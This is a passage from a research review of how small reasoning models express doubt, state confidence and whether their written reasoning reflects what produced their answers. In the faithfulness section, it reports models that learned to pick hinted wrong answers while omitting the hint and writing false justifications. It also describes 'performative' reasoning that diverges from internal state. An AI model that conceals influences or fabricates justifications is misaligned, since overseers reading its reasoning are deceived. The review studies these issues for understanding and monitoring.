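For R1 and o3-mini, the improvement was largest on SimpleQA with the prompts that asked for flaws. In one case, o3-mini answered a chemistry question wrongly with 95% confidence. Its stated confidence stayed at 95% after the neutral prompt but fell to 75% when it was asked to find flaws. The drop may not mean that it found the mistake, because a request for flaws could lower its confidence in everything. Any general reduction improves the calibration of an overconfident model. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right ones.

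These results are compatible with the benefits of reasoning in the 32B models. Podolak and Verma saw the largest gain when the model went from no reasoning to a few hundred tokens of it, whereas Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing their models to continue with "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration.

### Doubt in the trace, confidence in the answer

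Small reasoning models often express doubt in their traces but rarely state low confidence in their answers. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests whether confidence changes when models that accept images express doubt. The researchers cut the trace just before and just after a hesitation and compared the model's confidence in the same answer. For Qwen3-VL, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases and did not systematically drop in the rest. In one example, the model hesitated six times, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

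Stated confidence may instead reflect how committed the model is to its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had reasoning models state their confidence and then decide whether to answer or abstain. Their confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. A model that has considered several options and settled on one could therefore report high confidence even if its earlier reasoning expressed doubt.

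Final answers also contain few hedges when nobody asks about confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* found no hedge in about three quarters of wrong answers from five models with at least 27 billion parameters, run with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Most of the unhedged answers were plain statements, and only 2.1% of all wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely".

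The researchers also removed essential information from the questions. For example, they changed "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The wording of an answer therefore gave little indication that the model was guessing what the question meant.

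### Stopping when the model says it is sure

Even a crude confidence rating can be useful for deciding when a model should stop reasoning. *Think Just Enough* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) tested this on three 32B models. Whenever a model wrote "Wait", software paused it and asked how confident it was. If it chose "almost certain", the top level on a ten-phrase scale, it had to stop reasoning and give its final answer. Across five benchmarks, this cut reasoning tokens by 19% to 24%, and average accuracy rose slightly for all three models.

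The savings from stopping early don't require the confidence ratings to be very informative. Models often continue long after they have the right answer, so stopping at other points might work about as well, and the study didn't compare its method with stopping at random. The ratings were mostly in the top levels, and their correlation with a measure based on token probabilities was only 0.33.

The only small model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has had no reasoning training. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell much more when the software stopped it early. The researchers think this is partly because its stated confidence is less reliable and partly because it has no separate reasoning phase from which to recover an answer.

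### Training small models to state useful confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. One method, RLCR, uses the reward

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with 95% confidence scores about −0.90, and one with 20% confidence scores −0.04. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when c = p, so it pays the model to be honest.

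But training can only reward confidence levels that the model states. If Qwen3-8B almost never says 30%, it has little chance to learn when 30% is appropriate. Wang and colleagues therefore added a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They had the model answer each question 50 times, then set the target confidence for each response halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses were right, the target was 80% for those and 30% for the others. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of responses at each confidence level.

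| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: AUROC | Calibration error | Other benchmarks: AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence training | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Both | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

The combination made stated confidence much more informative in mathematics, the subject of the training, but only moderately so on other benchmarks. On those, fine-tuning alone nearly halved the calibration error but made the confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

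The AUROCs are calculated across answers to different questions, so some of the improvement could come from the model recognizing hard questions. The training targets also assigned different confidence levels to right and wrong attempts at the same question, but Wang and colleagues don't report how well the model learned to do that.

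## Do internal signals show uncertainty that the words do not?

Internal signals show some uncertainty that the words do not. As a model generates text, software can record the probability of every possible next token and the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute. A reader of the trace sees neither. In small reasoning models, both carry information about whether an answer is right, but neither clearly predicts errors better than simple measures of the text, such as its length. Visible doubt only partly coincides with internal changes.

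### The spread of next-token probabilities

The most common measure of spread is entropy, which is high when many continuations are plausible. Another is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose. The two measures can rank the same predictions in opposite orders. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25, but the entropy is 1 bit. If the chosen token has a probability of 15% and 1,000 others share the rest equally, p(1 − p) falls to 0.13, but the entropy rises to about 9 bits.

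In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) followed both measures through each trace and added a third, which estimates how much a token's probability would change if the model's parameters were slightly different. They interpret a high value as a sign that the training data gives the token little support.

They calculated all three measures at every step, once for the next token and once for the final answer the model went on to give, which produced six curves per trace. They summarized each curve with five numbers: three averages (over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter), the slope of a straight line fitted to the curve, and how well that line fits. A simple classifier, trained on traces marked right or wrong, used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right.

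The table shows the AUROC for three of their five models on GSM8K and ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. It also shows the AUROC of self-certainty, an older measure that averages over the whole trace and does not use the shape of the curve.

| Model | GSM8K: curves | GSM8K: self-certainty | ProntoQA: curves | ProntoQA: self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
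| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (not a reasoning model) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |

On GSM8K, the curves helped with R1-Distill but added nothing for Qwen3-0.6B. The study's best result, 0.807, came from a model without reasoning training, but that model's curves were almost useless on ProntoQA.

Uncertainty about the next token was usually higher throughout the wrong traces and fell less as they went on. Length could explain part of this, because wrong traces tend to be longer, and the same drop in uncertainty spread over more tokens gives a shallower slope per token. Grünefeld and colleagues don't compare their curves with trace length.

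They also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 from only the first 300 tokens of GSM8K traces. That may not be very early, because an ordinary model's whole solution to a grade-school problem is often about that long.

Surprisingly, the third measure was lower for wrong final answers than for right ones, which suggests that the training data supported the wrong answers better. A model could therefore go through poorly supported steps and still end on an answer that looks familiar.

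In one example, Qwen3-0.6B had to work out how much more likely an event with a probability of 50% is than one with a probability of 25%. The expected answer was the difference, 25%. The model's reasoning covered both the difference and the ratio, then settled on the ratio and gave 200%. At the sentence where it settled on the ratio, the model's uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But uncertainty also peaked in many other places, including at some headings, so someone who didn't already know where the error was couldn't have found it from the peaks alone.

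### Errors that leave no doubt to read

Suppose a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, and a model starts by wrongly assuming that the changes cancel out. Every later step follows easily from that assumption, so one continuation is nearly always much more likely than the rest. The trace has few forking tokens, the uncertain points where "wait" and "maybe" tend to appear, and it reads like a correct derivation. A second attempt may well start with the same assumption. If the model instead keeps switching between approaches, many continuations remain plausible and hesitation can appear in more places.

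Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, call these two patterns committed failure and persistent uncertainty. They tried to distinguish them by testing how much of a trace is needed to predict an error. They calculated the mean and maximum of five measures of spread over the first 128 tokens, over longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and over the full trace. For each length, they used a classifier to predict errors from these values. They scored it by the area under its precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), where a perfect classifier scores 1 and one that guesses at random scores about the error rate.

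If some opening part of the trace predicts errors better than the full trace, they count the case as committed failure and call the end of the best-predicting part the commitment point. If the full trace predicts errors best, they count the case as persistent uncertainty. They classified 14 of the 23 cases as committed failure and nine as persistent uncertainty. Most cases are combinations of a model and a benchmark. The table shows the three small models, with a dash for combinations they excluded, mostly because the model made too few or too many errors.

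| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Committed | Committed | Committed | Persistent |
| Qwen3.5-9B | – | – | Persistent | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Committed | Persistent | – | – |

The evidence for this division is weak. The pooled advantage of the best opening over the full trace was only 0.013, and for the small models it was never statistically distinguishable from zero. Thoria and colleagues used this advantage to classify cases as committed, so their prediction that committed cases would show it, which held in all 14, could not have failed. Choosing the best of several openings also makes the advantage look larger than it is. For Qwen3.5-2B on GPQA-Diamond, the first 512 tokens did better than the full trace but the first 1,024 did worse, which could easily be noise.

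The labels also describe a model's errors on a whole benchmark, not individual mistakes, so a reader can't use this method to tell whether a particular trace contains a committed error. Such errors surely exist, as when the small model miscalculated the square of 1000√14 without any hesitation.

Thoria and colleagues argue that repeated attempts can't expose a committed error because the model keeps making it. They tested this on GPQA-Diamond with 15 attempts per question, using Qwen3.5-9B and two larger models. In all three, agreement among the attempts predicted errors much better (PR-AUC about 0.78) than the spread of probabilities in a single trace (about 0.42). The three included Gemma 4 31B, which they classify as committed on this benchmark, so it can't have repeated its errors often enough to make agreement useless.

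The spread of probabilities can still show when more attempts are unnecessary. For Qwen3.5-9B, the 20% of questions with the most confident traces included almost none of the questions that a majority vote got wrong, so a user could skip the extra attempts on that 20%.

### Reading correctness from activations

A probe can look for signs of an error that don't appear in the next-token probabilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on reasoning models, including three small ones. They split each trace at expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively". Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the intermediate answer in each piece and marked it right or wrong. The researchers then recorded the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the end of the piece, a long list of numbers e. In its simplest form, the probe calculates

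p = σ(w · e + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Some of the probes have a small extra layer, but many worked well without it.

These are the results on MATH. The share of right answers comes from the training problems, so the comparison with accuracy is approximate.

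| Model | Intermediate answers that were right | Probe accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 84% | 0.04 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 80% | 87% | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77% | 80% | 0.03 |

The probes are well calibrated, but always predicting "right" would have been almost as accurate as the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. AUROC is a fairer measure because always predicting "right" would score only 0.5. The probe's AUROC for this model was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Althoubi got an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 by counting the tokens in each trace. The models and the answers tested differ, but the probe isn't obviously better than trace length.

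Some information about whether an answer will be right is available before the model writes it. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe predicted this with about 65% accuracy a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and 79% at the end. However, always predicting "right" would have been more accurate than the probe was at the earlier point.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer that scored above 0.85. This cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy on MATH only from 88.6% to 88.2%. A slightly lower threshold gave 87.4% accuracy, while stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens.

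They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information efficiently. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. A probe trained on labeled examples can combine activations in a way that no part of the network does. The model might also already use the information, imperfectly, to decide when to stop.

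The probe may partly be detecting easy questions rather than errors. Most intermediate answers to easy questions are right, so this would also make it stop early at the right times. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the probe separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

Probes also depend heavily on their training examples. The one trained on R1-Distill-Llama-8B's GSM8K traces had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in probes of this design trained on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small, which are all larger than the small models this report covers. Their average AUROC was 0.77 to 0.82 on the benchmark used for training but only 0.60 to 0.66 on others.

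### An internal measure of doubt

Braun and colleagues therefore developed a measure that doesn't require answers marked right or wrong. They started with words for uncertainty and certainty, sorted into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each word, they estimated which change in the activations would make the model more likely to write it. They averaged these changes for the uncertainty words in each category and subtracted the average for the certainty words. The result is a direction in activation space that points from certainty toward uncertainty.

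The combined score is the average entropy of the trace multiplied by how closely the activations align with the four directions at the marker that ends the reasoning. Its AUROC, averaged over the three models and four benchmarks, was 0.711, compared with 0.673 for average entropy and 0.686 for trace length. Among answers of similar length, the AUROCs of the combined score and entropy each fell by less than 0.02. The AUROC of length fell to 0.524 because this comparison removes most of the differences in length.

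The researchers also tested what happens when a trace gets longer without gaining information. Gemma 4 first answered 24 simple questions, such as what color snow is, with no reasoning. They then inserted up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) as the reasoning, kept the same answer, and checked that it was still the model's most likely continuation.

Measures that sum uncertainty over the tokens rose with each number counted, while measures that average it fell because counting is very predictable. Alignment with the doubt directions changed a little and then leveled off. A long stretch of routine calculation could similarly lower a trace's average entropy, even if the one step that mattered was very uncertain.

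The activations can also show doubt that is too weak to appear in words. When Braun and colleagues translated the activations at the end of the reasoning into the words they most favored, uncertainty words were in the top 15 for at most 0.1% of traces. Yet alignment with the doubt directions alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73, depending on the model. Other words are expected to dominate at that point because the model is about to write its answer.

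In several published examples, adding one of the directions to Qwen3.5-27B's activations made the model hesitate over simple questions. This shows that the directions can affect what the model writes, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show.

### What comes before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for the activations that make a small model more or less likely to write "wait". They used a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations of two related models, here R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, into a shared set of features. Each feature ideally corresponds to one recognizable pattern.

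They found a small set of features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". When they changed these features directly, the model reasoned in different ways: it started again from the beginning, recalled something it had learned, expressed uncertainty or double-checked its work.

Several internal features can lead this model to write "wait", and only some of them lead to expressions of uncertainty. This could help explain why counting doubt markers works so unevenly. The result also goes beyond the finding by Ward and colleagues that one pattern of activations can make the same model backtrack.

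### Does doubt coincide with a change of answer?

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares what a model writes with the answer it will eventually give. A probe uses the model's activations up to some point in a trace to predict which multiple-choice option it will finally choose, right or wrong. A separate language model, the monitor, reads only the text up to the same point and judges whether the first model has settled on an option. The paper mainly studies two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

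On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict R1's final choice from the start, long before the monitor could. In one case, the probe predicted from the first step, with more than 90% confidence, that R1 would choose a particular definition of "New World Order". R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the monitor improved at about the same rate.

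Small models showed less of this on MMLU-Redux. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The gap between probe and monitor was also narrower in the smaller R1-Distill models, at least in the first half of the trace. The questions are harder for these models, so they seem to need more of the reasoning to reach an answer.

The researchers then examined whether R1 expresses doubt when its expected answer is already settled. The monitor labeled turning points, the steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence in the final choice stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others.

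Visible doubt is more common when the internal prediction is less certain. But the abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large internal shifts is too strong, because the confident traces had almost half as many per step. The confident traces probably also come from easier questions, so this may be another case of visible doubt increasing with difficulty.

If doubt reflected a change in the expected answer, the two should also occur close together. They did in one trace, where R1 was heading toward an answer based on Python 2 and then corrected itself in the text because the question was about Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

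Boppana and colleagues found no overall tendency for turning points in the visible reasoning to follow internal changes in confidence. They looked for changes of at least 20% in the probability of the leading option, then counted turning points in the next ten steps. In R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a change as at other times on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, turning points tended to come before the internal change. The results also varied with the window size and threshold. The researchers did not repeat this analysis on the small models.

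### Confidence and the decision to go on

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues tested whether internal confidence can cause backtracking (*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, 2026). They used three 32B models and about 9,400 traces from five benchmarks. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed that answer about five to nine times on average before they stopped.

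After each proposal, the researchers added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the probability the model gave each digit. They averaged the activations for 100 high-confidence proposals and subtracted the average for 100 low-confidence ones. The result is a confidence direction, which they could add to or subtract from the model's activations as it wrote.

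The table shows how this changed the probability that the word after a proposal was one such as "wait" or "but". The last column shows how strongly the activations' alignment with the direction, without any intervention, correlated with whether the model stopped there.

| Model | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Correlation with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +36 points | −22 points | 0.49 |
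| Qwen3-32B | +42 points | −22 points | 0.64 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +40 points | −34 points | 0.00 |

The effect was largely one-way. Cheng and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It changed backtracking about as much as the first did, but changed stated confidence much less. Confidence therefore seems to be distinct from the tendency to backtrack and able to influence it.

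Continually raising confidence after the model had proposed an answer shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Lowering confidence added about 2,500 tokens. Raising confidence from the start was riskier. It reduced Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 80.8% to 75.8%, while starting the intervention after 5,000 tokens reduced it only to 79.2%. Doubt early in a trace may be more useful than doubt about an answer the model has already checked.

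These interventions show that the confidence direction can control backtracking. Correlations measured without intervention are better evidence of whether it normally does, and they differ between models. In all three, "wait" and similar words were less likely when the activations aligned more closely with high confidence. But in R1-Distill, this alignment was unrelated to whether the model stopped. Olmo and Qwen3-32B were trained with reinforcement learning, while R1-Distill learned only by imitation, as most small reasoning models do. If training explains the difference, words of doubt in small models could reflect internal confidence even though the decision to stop does not.

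The confidence direction is also based on the models' stated confidence, not on whether their answers are right, so a wrong answer can score high on it. Models sometimes stop reasoning without being confident. In some traces, the model comments on how much time it has spent and then accepts its current answer.

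## Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

The written reasoning often produces the answer, at least in part. When a small model can't answer a question immediately, its answer depends heavily on what the reasoning contains. But the reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer, and a correct answer can follow incorrect steps.

Researchers test whether the written reasoning produced the answer in three main ways. In a hint test, they add a clue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and check whether a model that switches to A mentions the clue in its trace. In an editing test, they cut, scramble or replace the trace and see whether the answer changes. In a validity check, they check whether the steps in the trace correctly lead to the answer.

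The same trace can pass one test and fail others. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write a bad argument for buying 6 packs of pens, and that argument leads it to answer A. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the answer depends on it. But the argument doesn't mention the professor, and its arithmetic is wrong.

### Planting a hint

A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, strongly influenced the recent debate. When a hint changed the answer, only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity can't explain the omissions. Both models' traces also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

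In another test, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most scenarios they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of traces. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, two of which are small, unlike Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a model changed its answer to the hinted option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method searched the traces for keywords first, then used three other AI judges for unclear cases.

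The table shows how often eight of the models acknowledged the hint.

| Model | Parameters | Claude as judge | Keywords and other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7B | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9B | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32B | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685B | 89.9% | 97.6% |
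| Seed-1.6-Flash | Undisclosed | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Both small models are below the overall rate of 69.7%, but the number of parameters a model uses for each token explains only about 7% of the variation between models. Which of the two OLMo models does better depends on the method, with the larger ahead on the first and the smaller ahead on the second.

The rates also depend on how the test is designed. Young's rate for R1 is almost twice Anthropic's, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The 57% for OLMo-3-7B-Think could therefore be quite different in another version of the test.

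Some switches to the hinted option may have had nothing to do with the hint. One of Young's six hints only reordered the options so that the wrong one came first, and models switched to it in 186 of nearly 6,000 runs, or about 3%. If about 3% of answers would switch anyway, that would explain less than a tenth of the switches after the professor's hint, but more than a quarter of those after the hint that presented the wrong option as the model's choice in an earlier conversation, which changed only 11% of answers. Models acknowledged this last hint least often (35.5%), and in some of the runs where they didn't mention it, it may not have affected their answer.

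The trace still reveals more than the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched traces and final answers for words related to the hint. In cases where a model followed a hint, only the trace contained such words 55.4% of the time, and neither did 11.8% of the time. The trace-only share was 58.9% for OLMo-3-7B-Think and 32.2% for Nemotron-Nano-9B. An answer that just names an option has no room for an explanation, so the gap between trace and answer doesn't have to mean that models hide anything. Some of the keywords, such as "source" and "evaluation", could also appear in a long trace for reasons unrelated to the hint.

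### Can a trace omit the hint and still be faithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's answer depends on a huge number of internal calculations, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. They tested this mainly on three ordinary instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under the hint test, at least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful in every combination of model, dataset and hint. They then applied other tests to the same traces.

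In an editing test, replacing the whole reasoning trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B, so at least some of the traces had affected the answer.

They also trained the model to unlearn one step of its trace at a time, then asked it to answer without writing a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This is weaker evidence that the model used its written text, because the test changes the model's parameters and removes the text. A trace also counts if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, so traces with more steps have more chances to count.

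Another experiment sampled 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. With 16 responses and the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the other two models. For hints in the question's metadata or in black squares that marked an option, the chance barely changed with the number of responses. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many responses leave out the hint because space is limited.

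But a model that mentions the professor in only one trace out of ten has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Someone reading a single trace would still find no mention of the hint nine times out of ten. Zaman and Srivastava argue that chance mentions would increase similarly for every kind of hint, but a hint that a model almost never mentions would still produce a flat line.

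Their best evidence separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given the question x and the trace c. Adding the hint changes the question to x′, and the model then writes a new trace c′. The two effects, averaged over many questions, are

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint from the question but keep the trace the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the probability of "6 packs" is 10% with the original question and trace. If adding the professor's hint but keeping the original trace raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If keeping the original question but using the trace written after the hint raises it from 10% to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 points.

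With the professor's hint, the indirect effect through the trace was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. So these traces influenced the answers and were not just added after the model had settled on one. But there would also be an indirect effect if the model wrote an argument only because the professor favored an option. The trace would then help cause the answer without showing why the model made that argument.

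The disagreement is therefore partly about what a faithful trace has to include. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint doesn't prove the rest of the trace is false. But for someone trying to find out why an answer is wrong, the professor's hint, which the trace omits, may be the most important fact.

One weakness of the study is the AI judge that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint. It found only 31% of the traces that did, and only 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned the hint. The researchers repeated the editing and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

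They also translated internal activations into words. Terms related to the hint sometimes appeared in these translations near phrases such as "however", even though the hint never appeared in the trace. So a change of direction in the text could reflect an influence that isn't stated there. The researchers selected places where such terms appeared, so this doesn't show how often "however" reflects an unstated influence.

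### Right answers with wrong steps

A trace can also fail to explain an answer because its steps don't lead to that answer. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) gives the example of a model that has to find 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes that the result is 12. The answer is right, but the model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the written steps can't have produced the 12.

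Advani analyzed 10,734 reasoning traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small models without reasoning training. The questions covered grade-school mathematics, science and facts that the model had to combine from several sources. Three AI judges scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and a trace counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, the reasoning was flawed for 50% of Mistral's right answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's.

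These rates depend on how many steps a trace has. A three-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.67 and counts as flawed, but a ten-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.9 and passes. The rates also seem too high for mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right number by accident. On GSM8K, Advani's judges found flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63% of the right answers, while Nyandwi and colleagues' judge labeled only 7.9% of small reasoning models' traces on MATH-500 as lucky guesses. The models, problems and definitions differ, but many of the flaws Advani's judges found were probably minor or harmless.

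### Traces from the wrong problem

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems, such as one that asks how many organs a salt marsh contains, given some facts about its manatees. Because the quantities each step should use are known exactly, a program can check the reasoning's validity without an AI judge. It checks that every step uses those quantities and calculates correctly.

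The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems that take up to 15 operations. Some models learned from correct traces, and others from traces whose opening sentences had their tokens scrambled, traces from a different problem, or answers alone. The table shows their accuracy. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
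|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on traces from other problems answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly, although every trace it wrote was about the wrong problem. This isn't strong evidence that traces don't matter, because the model trained without traces answered 88% correctly. The model with mismatched traces succeeded mostly on short problems. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15, close to the score for always answering zero. It had learned to solve easy problems internally while writing irrelevant text.

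On harder problems, traces could help a lot even when they were invalid. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces. None of its traces passed the check, but the later sentences were still readable and could contain much of the calculation.

Even the model trained only on correct traces wrote some invalid ones. They accompanied 0.5% of its right answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23, more operations than it saw in training. Nearly half of the invalid traces at 23 operations were malformed, so a careful reader could notice the problem. Most of the rest looked fine but used the wrong quantity at some step. The program counts this as an error even if the wrong quantity has the same value as the right one, so some of these mistakes were harmless.

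Features that look like good planning can also come from the training text. The model trained on correct traces calculated only the quantities it needed in 99.9% of its own traces on 15-operation problems. For a model trained on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, the share was 40%. Small reasoning models probably acquire much of their visible doubt from their training text too.

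Puduppully and colleagues did not measure whether the traces were faithful, and an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. They warn against applying the results directly to the most advanced systems, because the models they studied are tiny and the problems artificial. The same caution applies to a 7-billion-parameter model, which is more than 50 times as large and has learned from ordinary text.

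### Replacing the trace of a trained model

Ballon and colleagues tested whether existing reasoning models use the content of their traces. Besides cutting traces short, they replaced them with three kinds of text of the same length: the same tokens in random order, a trace from another question, and random tokens. The model then had to answer immediately. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro without a trace and the change in percentage points with each kind of text.

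| Model | No trace | Own trace | Own trace, shuffled | Another question's trace | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | +29.2 | +6.7 | −6.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | +18.1 | +4.7 | −7.2 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | +26.2 | +6.2 | −14.1 | −0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | +32.1 | +10.5 | −18.4 | −1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4% | +33.1 | +10.8 | −13.3 | −1.6 |

The model's own trace helped far more than any substitute, so its benefit doesn't come just from extra length or a thoughtful style. Some of the benefit at the end comes from the trace stating the answer, which the model can simply copy. But the models often couldn't give that answer without reasoning, so writing the trace must have helped them find it. (The smaller gain for Qwen3-8B is partly due to its "boxed" formatting.)

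A trace from another question lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 and gpt-oss by 6 to 18 points. This is consistent with the 82% that Puduppully and colleagues found, because their model was trained from the start on irrelevant traces. Qwen3 and gpt-oss were trained on traces that were usually about the question, so their answers depend on what the trace contains.

Models can rely too much on written reasoning. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led Qwen3-4B to a wrong answer on GPQA-Diamond and gave them to Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer 54% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 40% of the time when it could continue reasoning first. The two models would make some of the same mistakes anyway, but the drop suggests that much of the error came from the text and that further reasoning could sometimes correct it.

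These experiments show that the text affects the answer, but not that it describes the model's internal process.

### Do small models depend more on their traces?

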